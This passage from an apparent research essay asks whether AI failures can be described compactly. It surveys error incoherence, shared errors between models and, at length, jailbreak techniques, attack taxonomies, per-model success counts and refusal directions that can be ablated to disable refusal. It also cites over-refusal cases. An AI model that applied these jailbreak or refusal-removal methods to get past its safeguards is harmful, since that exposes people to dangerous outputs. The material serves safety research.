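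The method imagines a gambler who bets before each session that no new kind of failure will turn up. If the true chance of a new kind is at least u, the bets are at best fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Reaching 20 times the stake is therefore good evidence that the chance is below u. At u = 5%, the largest allowed bet increases the stake by 5% after a session with nothing new and reduces it by 95% after a session with something new, so reaching 20 times the stake would take 62 sessions in a row with nothing new. The real procedure needs more because it spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting times.

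On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, this bound was tighter than Good–Turing bounds, including one that is valid only if the data are checked once. Li, Hays and colleagues let the developer choose what counts as a new failure. For example, a failure can count as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it, which links the estimate to how many fixes a model needs.

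### What software testing has found

Software engineers have been looking for rare failures for longer. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treated the search for bugs as a search for undiscovered species in order to use estimation methods from ecology. Much of the data comes from *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes.

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time spent testing almost 300 open-source programs. A tester with twice as many machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines. If each new bug requires twice as many, ten more require 1,024 times as many. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a similar pattern in a seven-day experiment, where the amount of code the tests reached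 grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

If the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of the number of tests, then after ten times as many tests, the next one is a tenth as likely to reveal a new bug. The remaining bugs are hard to find because random inputs seldom trigger them, so ordinary users should seldom encounter them either. An attacker may find them more easily by choosing inputs deliberately instead of at random.

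The quantization model predicts a slower decline for AI failures. In a large sample, the number of kinds found would grow as N^(1/(α+1)), where N is the number of failures. With α = 1, twice as many failures would include about 41% more kinds. With α = 0.083, they would include about 90% more, so the number of kinds would grow almost in proportion to the number of failures.

The species analogy has problems that also apply to AI. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) objects that it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same bug, and that successive tests aren't independent. Discoveries also don't tail off steadily. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined projects with over 200 known bugs and often found bursts of discovery between quiet periods, so a quiet month is weak evidence that few bugs remain.

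Better search can also change how much effort it takes to find new failures. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up fuzzing by a factor greater than the number of machines, and suggests that this may threaten the law Böhme and Falk proposed. In the scenarios that *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled, a simple fuzzer stopped finding vulnerabilities after a few months, while more creative methods still found new ones ten years later. A low estimate of unseen failures therefore applies only to the kind of testing that produced it.

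## Do stronger models fail more randomly, and do they fail alike?

Testers usually run each input once and record a success or a failure. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so some failures come from chance rather than from the input, and no rule about inputs can describe them.

Take a question with four options whose right answer is A, and put it to two models 30 times each.

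| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

To get these figures, write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. *Bias* is the distance from the model's average answer to the right answer. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the single answers to that average. The second model's average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), so its squared bias is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The two parts add up to the total error:

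error = bias² + variance.

*Error incoherence* is the variance divided by the error, here 0.72/1.2. For a whole test, it is the sum of the questions' variances divided by the sum of their errors.

One bit is enough to record that the first model always fails on this question. Recording which of the second model's attempts failed takes about 29 bits, nearly one per attempt, because the input is the same every time and can't be used to predict which attempts fail. Any rule that picks out this question has a precision of only 60% for the second model. The failure rate can still be predictable. If the model fails 60% of the time on questions of this sort, a developer can send those questions to a person, or ask the model 30 times and take the most common answer, which here is the right one.

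### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured error incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and in the open Qwen3 family. It used at least 30 attempts per question on GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of safety questions, some about being disconnected. For the multiple-choice tests, its main measure is based on the logarithms of probabilities instead of squared distance, but the paper reports that both give similar results.

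On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten random sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers for each set. Some of the variance therefore comes from differences in the prompt. If a particular set of examples reliably misleads a model, that failure could follow a rule even though it counts as variance here.

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error incoherence rose with length in every setting. Questions that take longer are also harder, so they also compared longer-than-median and shorter-than-median attempts at the same question. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. On SWE-bench, attempts with more actions showed the same pattern.

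A critic on the forum LessWrong suggested that the questions, rather than the models, could explain the correlation between longer reasoning and more scattered answers. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look right, while a long argument can make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers no matter who was reasoning, so the correlation would be real but would not show that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

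Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, which also counts against this explanation. If length alone scattered the answers, a larger budget should have increased incoherence. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with larger budgets are better at going back and correcting themselves, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work.

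Reasoning length is easy to measure without knowing the right answer, so it could serve as a warning of errors. Questions that draw longer reasoning do have more errors. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, so an unusually long attempt mainly indicates that another attempt might give a different answer.

### Does size make errors more random?

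Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models generally did better, and their errors on the easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

Error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2, total error drops from 1 to 0.3, but incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions, where bias fell faster than variance as models grew.

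The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. The blog post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* calls this emphasis selective, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of MMLU questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In Llama 3, it did not rise even in the hardest group. One of the researchers replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that greater size at least doesn't reliably make errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues' revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent", which seems fair.

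Two of the settings in which capability and incoherence rose together provide little evidence about repeated attempts at a question. One was a survey of opinions, in which some of the 11 participants ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence.

The other was an experiment with small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by taking small steps downhill. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

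These networks always chose their most probable output, so each one would take the same path every time from a given starting point, and the variance is between starting points. A network that always goes astray from one corner of the space has high variance by this measure, even though "it fails when it starts in that corner" would be a good description of its failures. The experiment is therefore evidence about which part of the error shrinks first, but not about whether the rest is random in the sense used for the 30 attempts.

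### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

Hägele and colleagues argue that if the errors of capable models are mostly variance, future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which the measure doesn't capture. By that measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while a model with almost no bias and a little variance is highly incoherent, even if it hardly ever makes a mistake. The post adds that small networks miss the optimiser's target because they lack the ability to reach it, not because they have a different target.

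One of the researchers agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researchers still think their main inference holds, that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next.

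Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single number mixes at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. If so, part of the variance may follow rules that can't be seen in the total.

### Errors that repeat every time

Short factual questions show nearly the opposite trend. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. For each question, they took a model's most probable answer and drew 15 more with some randomness. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers meant the same wrong thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors, which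 agrees with Hägele and colleagues' finding on easy questions.

Self-consistent errors are good candidates for description by a rule, but they are hard to notice. A common way to detect mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the meanings of its answers differ. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, this method scored 0.88 at telling inconsistent errors from correct science answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On self-consistent errors, it scored 0.46.

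*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tested how often models repeated known dangerous medical mistakes when the clinical situation was reworded. Among models with equal benchmark performance, the more self-consistent ones repeated the mistakes more often, though the association weakened considerably when the researchers left out one of the consistency tests.

For longer tasks, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found only modest consistency from run to run. The newest models were not reliably more consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The paper suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more. Whether errors become more random as models grow therefore seems to depend heavily on task length.

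### One fabrication leads to another

Long answers may scatter because an early mistake affects what follows. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) split long answers from Qwen3 models into separate claims and checked whether each had factual support. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next one 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 1.71.

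Over the same range, the chance that the next claim after a supported one was unsupported fell from 74% to 29%. Multiplying by the ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, which is about 80% for the smaller model and 50% for the larger. The larger model is more reliable in both cases, but an unsupported claim raises its risk of another by about 21 percentage points, compared with 6 for the smaller model.

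The study's other main result follows the same pattern. On one set of long factual answers, the share of unsupported claims at the start fell from 63% in the smallest model to 11% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the relative increase in that share over the course of the answer grew from 14% to 153%. By the end, the smallest model was fabricating about 72% of its claims and the largest about 28%. The title claims that reliability gets worse with scale, which is true of the relative increase but not of the number of false claims a reader encounters.

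Chakrabarti also tested whether neighbouring claims fail together simply because they concern the same obscure subject. The effect remained when the analysis included only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. Another experiment compared a model's word probabilities with those of a stronger model. Where the two diverged sharply, Chakrabarti made the weaker model less likely to choose words on which the disagreement was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. This removed 35% to 74% of later fabrications in six models, which is good evidence that particular word choices set off later errors, although some of the benefit may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

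Chakrabarti also split the disagreement with the stronger model into an average part and a part that varies between candidate words. The varying part's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. This resembles the shift from bias to variance in Hägele and colleagues' work, but it measures spread across possible next words instead of across repeated attempts.

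Errors within an answer tend to follow other errors, so compounding gives a rule for when they occur. A reader can use this rule only if they know that an earlier claim was false. The model's uncertainty is less helpful for detecting errors after the first one. A measure of uncertainty based on how much the model's sampled answers differ was 28% to 34% lower for later fabrications in a run than for the first.

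### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A description of one model's failures is more useful if it applies to other models too. Among image classifiers, the images a stronger model gets wrong are mostly ones a weaker model also gets wrong. Language models can fail alike by missing the same questions, giving the same wrong answers, or both.

Raw agreement exaggerates the resemblance between accurate models. If two unrelated models are each right 90% of the time, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by luck. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

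κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 80% accuracy and four options, it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.65. If they agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. κ is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

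Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. On two broad benchmarks, similarity (κ) rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of accuracy differently, by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, when random picks would agree about 13% of the time. More accurate pairs agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. In their regression for the first leaderboard,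 two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy would agree on about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points.

Part of this convergence may come from the tests. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, and a better model can rule out the implausible ones, which leaves every good model with the same plausible distractor. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models appear to share errors, because two models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong. These mistakes matter more as scores rise. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, they can account for at most 4% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to 40% of those of a model that scores 95%.

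### The same wrong option

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average may include questions that only one model missed, which would raise it because they would count as full agreement.

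The models overlapped much less in which questions they missed. All 15 answered 95 questions correctly and all 15 missed only 5, while on the other 205 some models were right and others wrong. A list of one model's failures would therefore be a poor guide to which questions another would miss, although the wrong answers themselves would be similar. Failures on some of the hardest questions followed a describable pattern, in which the models tended to choose a specific option over answers such as "both" or "none of the above". Other hard questions were unfair because they depended on a document missing from the prompt or on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data.

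A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. The vote did beat the average model, which scored about 75%. If 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, so shared mistakes made the vote much less accurate.

Forecasts appear to converge as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If three forecasters give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have the same error, even if 10% was the best possible estimate.

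Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another, because nobody gets a warning if both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability of this as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10%, two independent models would both accept 1% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 4.2%, and one of 0.26 to 3.3%.

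Those two correlations come from their tests of 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activations. The first is the average for pairs of models from the same family, and the second is the average for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs (8.9%, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs), and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. Choosing a more accurate checker matters more than choosing one from another company.

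Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72, and both also accept that it is more than 72, they share an error. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of answers. A detector trained on known shared errors scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only about 0.65 on new datasets (guessing scores 0.5), so what it learned was partly specific to a subject.

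### Shared between models, random between runs

Errors can vary randomly from one attempt to the next and still be common to many models. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and models X and Y always answer 75 of them correctly. Each of the other 25 has one tempting wrong option, which each model picks with a 40% chance, independently on every attempt. Both models then average 90% accuracy.

In a single run, X and Y will both fail on about 25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4 questions, whereas unrelated models of the same accuracy would share only 1 failure. Whenever both fail, they choose the same wrong answer. Yet 60% of each model's error is variance, and X repeats only 4 of its 10 errors when it takes the test again, the same number it shares with Y. The rule "one of the 25 hard questions" covers every failure of both models with a precision of 40%, but nobody can predict from the questions alone which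 attempts will fail. Asking either model each question many times and taking the most common answer would remove almost all the errors. If the chance of error on each hard question were 60%, the most common answer would be wrong on almost all of them.

This also helps reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues' much higher figures cover only questions that both models get wrong, and they compare one answer from each model, so a mistake can count as shared even if the models don't both make it every time.

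*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates these parts in real data. It compares small models' errors across questions that call for rough numerical estimates. On three of four datasets, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two attempts by the same model and about 0.6 between attempts by different models. The variation between runs was essentially unrelated across models. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main source of the shared error.

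If errors vary about equally widely in every model, these correlations imply that roughly 60% of the variation in error is shared across models, 30% is specific to one model but repeatable, and 10% is noise between runs. So for short estimates by small models, a rule could in principle capture most of the error, because most of it is stable between runs. About two thirds of that stable part would carry over to another model.

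## Do jailbreaks reduce to a few techniques or mechanisms?

Jailbreaks are worst-case failures, like adversarial images, but *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that people can usually see how a jailbreak works and that one jailbreak often applies to many different requests. Jailbreaks are therefore more likely than faint pixel patterns to have a short description in words. Such a description could list the techniques attackers use or identify a shared cause inside the model.

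### Two causes and what they predict

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. The first is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set the first two aims against the third. For example, harmless-looking instructions about the style of an answer may leave little room for a refusal. When Wei and colleagues reversed one such set of instructions, the attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 25% to zero.

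The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns from a huge range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore be able to answer requests in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse harmful ones in that form.

Neither weakness should disappear as models grow. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to do, which is the same at any size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because each new ability may give attackers another way to write a request.

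A comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the larger GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests fits this account. When the requests were written in one standard encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them and gave harmful answers to 3%, while GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. Three role-play attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 (50% to 75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (78% to 97%). The two models also differed in their safety training, so size may not explain either difference.

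The two causes describe failures briefly but imprecisely. Checking whether a new prompt falls outside a model's safety training requires knowing what that training contained, and models still refuse many unusual prompts. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to be more precise by classifying weaknesses according to the domains of language that a model's training covered.

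Combining techniques can also jailbreak a model on requests where each technique fails alone. On Claude v1.3, three simple attacks succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, while an attack that combined all three succeeded on 21. The simple attacks together could have succeeded on at most 17 different requests, so at least four requests got a harmful answer only when the techniques were combined. A list of techniques with their separate success rates would have missed these failures.

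### Primitives, composites and variants

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a vocabulary for such combinations in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). A *primitive* is a single technique, such as a fictional setting or an appeal to false authority. A *composite* is a combination of primitives in a particular arrangement. A *variant* is a composite with every remaining detail fixed, and it is what a tester runs.

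Their collection has 67 primitives. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 are optional additions, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. A variant uses one primitive from the first group, any selection of the additions, and at most one transformation and one follow-up. That gives

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6 billion

combinations. Some of them aren't valid, and Timm and colleagues put the number of usable variants at over 100 million. Naming any one of the 6 billion takes about 33 bits. So "how many jailbreaks are there?" can be answered with 67 or with over 100 million, depending on whether one counts primitives or variants.

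Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 variants chosen at random and 500 that an experienced tester put together. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous domains, such as biological weapons.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
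| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's variants relied on a small set of primitives that tended to work. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the variants built this expert's way were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of variants in general. Its failures within this collection are therefore quite describable. The last two models had none.

The two searches also produced almost identical rankings of Grok's and Gemini's weak spots, with a correlation of 0.93 across ten model-domain pairs. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert attacked the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover different ones. However, both searches drew on the same 67 primitives, so neither could have found a new technique, which weakens this evidence. The study also left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses. These can succeed where fixed prompts fail, so the two models with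 zeros in the table may still have jailbreaks.

### Where one technique ends and another begins

Other taxonomies divide the techniques differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message jailbreaks into four families, eight categories and seventeen mechanisms. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests systems that supervise language models, uses three categories and thirteen techniques. *SoK* (2026) maps older classifications onto a new one called PIAtlas, which splits one older class, "pragmatic techniques" (including persuasion and role play), across four of its families.

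All of these lists are short, but any list written to organise a benchmark would be short. The lists also disagree, which suggests that the boundaries between categories depend partly on each list's purpose. The MLCommons benchmark classifies each attack by its dominant mechanism, which makes the list tidier but hides attacks that combine mechanisms.

Real attackers may favour a few mechanisms, even if the boundaries between them are uncertain. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, often combined with other techniques. We would expect this if attackers can still exploit mismatched generalisation. But the researchers chose the 28 to cover a range of realistic attacks, so the proportion may not hold for attacks in general.

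### A dictionary of jailbreak skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones, where a skill is a reusable tactic such as presenting a request as academic work. An automated pipeline extracted 16,901 skills from the attacks in 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, then compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 entries. Language models wrote a readable description of each entry.

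Dabas and colleagues tested this idea by building the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and trying to reconstruct the skills in later attacks from it. Reconstructing a later skill required a weighted combination of five to seven entries on average.

A short dictionary can still span an enormous set. There are

C(397, 5) ≈ 80 billion

ways to choose five entries, and naming one of them takes about 36 bits. With seven entries there are about 290 trillion ways, and a name takes 48 bits. The weights would add more. If recombination explains new jailbreaks, then each one has a short description, but nobody could test them all or list them in advance.

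The project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu* describes the compression as roughly 35-fold, but 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The lower figure may count only the skills from before the cutoff, which would then number about 13,900. Either way, the ratio compares numbers of entries, not the lengths of their descriptions.

The saving would be smaller in a two-part code. If writing out a skill takes 200 bits, or about twenty words, a full list of 16,901 skills takes about 3.4 million bits. The dictionary takes 79,000 bits, and expressing every skill as a choice of five entries adds 608,000, so the total is about a fifth of the full list. Even this overstates the saving, because the dictionary reconstructs the skills only approximately. Some of the saving must also come from removing repeats, since the list averages over 500 skills per paper and few papers introduce hundreds of new tactics.

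The quality of the reconstructions is harder to assess. As the dictionary covered more attacks, the average explanatory score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The project page gives neither the scale nor the judge. That score would be high on a five-point scale, but it would still need a baseline, because with 80 billion possible combinations, some set of five entries may seem to explain almost any tactic. Scoring a list of ordinary sales techniques against the same dictionary would show how much of the result is specific to jailbreaks.

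Dabas and colleagues take the levelling off as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new. But the score could also level off below its maximum if a tenth of every new attack were truly novel, because adding more old attacks to the dictionary would eventually stop helping. The share of later skills that need a new dictionary entry would be a more direct measure of novelty, and it is close to what the Good–Turing method estimates. The later attacks also come from only about three months of published research, where researchers tend to build on one another's methods and an attacker with a wholly new idea has no reason to publish it.

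Even a complete dictionary of tactics would describe attacks, not a model's failures. Many of the tactics are also common in innocent prompts. For example, students present real coursework questions as coursework, and programmers ask for code. A rule that flags any prompt containing a known tactic could therefore have high coverage and very low precision. Claude v1.3 had a similar problem. It had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. Other attacks still succeeded. Training on combinations of dictionary entries, which Dabas and colleagues also tried, is an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

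### Does refusal have a single cause?

Techniques that look different may all act on the same part of a model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for that part by comparing a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests:

r = (average activity on harmful requests) − (average activity on harmless requests).

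The result, r, is a direction in the model's activation space. Each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, had an effective r. Removing the part of the activations that lay along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

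If this is right, refusal depends on a single quantity that a program can measure in the model. That quantity would be a compact description of what a jailbreak has to overcome, but a person couldn't use it to recognise a jailbreak from the prompt alone.

Later work complicates the picture. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found whole *cones* of directions that control refusal. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

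λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions.

Removing one direction in an early layer can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because those layers mix them, so perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong in every layer when the others were removed, and they found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the original direction. Refusal therefore seems to have at least a few partly separate mechanisms, and there may be more, since all the searches used the same target responses.

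To test whether the reason for a refusal matters, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction in the model's activations for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often a model refused. The main difference was in the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral objections to expressions of confusion.

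Removing directions gave a different result. In Gemma 2, removing any one category's direction reversed at most 14% of refusals of harmful requests, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81%. The mixed direction also did best in Llama 3 and Qwen, at 70% and 87%, although one category's direction reached 74% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a core of internal features and also have a long tail of features specific to particular styles and subjects. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues' direction worked so broadly, since they drew their harmful requests from four datasets.

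The same paper reports elsewhere that removing the direction for safety refusals eliminates most such refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures for single directions. Each direction also came from only 32 prompts of each kind, so some of the differences may be noise.

Two other findings suggest that "refusal" covers more than one process. *Minionese* (2026) cites evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse, and may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that mistaken refusals of harmless requests span more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

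This simple structure may result from repetitive training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of a model with 1 billion parameters, links refusal being concentrated in a few directions to training examples in which refusals begin with the same phrases. More varied openings spread refusal over more directions and made it harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, developers who vary the openings to make refusal more robust will also make its mechanism harder to describe.

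### Do different attacks disable refusal in the same way?

Even if a model refuses through a single mechanism, different jailbreaks could defeat it in different ways. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of attack on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models. For the harmful requests on which each attack succeeded, they measured how it changed the model's average activity. All four attacks shifted this activity away from refusal, along the direction that Arditi and colleagues had described, far more than chance would predict.

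Some reduction in refusal-related activity is unavoidable, because any prompt that gets an answer probably produces less of it than one that gets a refusal. Yu and colleagues also ran the attacks while holding that activity at its usual level for harmful requests, and the attacks almost stopped working. This is better evidence that the attacks work by reducing the activity. But raising it makes models refuse harmless requests too, so it might also block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way.

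They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests as usual, but sometimes first removed the shared refusal direction from its activity, so that it had to learn to refuse without that direction. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 27% → 13% | 64% → 17% | 61% → 12% |
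| Rewriting by another model | 30% → 12% | 70% → 22% | 38% → 9% |
| Evolutionary search | 2% → 1% | 77% → 29% | 13% → 7% |
| Templates written by people | 7% → 6% | 73% → 7% | 26% → 10% |
| Direct removal of the direction | 53% → 10% | 86% → 21% | 93% → 19% |

None of the first four attacks was part of the training, so one internal description helped against several techniques. But this doesn't show that the direction is the common cause. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests had already reduced the success of hand-written templates against Mistral from 73% to 15%. Against optimised suffixes on Llama 3, two methods that disturb the model in other ways did slightly better, with attack success rates of 9% and 12%.

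Several of the still-successful attacks that Yu and colleagues examined had moved the model into another language or an informal dialect, unlike the prompts they had used to compute the direction. Mismatched generalisation therefore affected the defence too.

### Can a predictor recognise a new method?

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a classifier trained to predict whether some methods succeed should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 attempts, based on 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests. For five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Each probe predicted whether an attempt would succeed, using only activity from before the model produced any output.

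On new attempts with familiar methods, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Guessing would score 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was usually below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. They transferred better only for a Mistral model without dedicated safety training. Probes that could learn more complicated patterns did not transfer reliably either.

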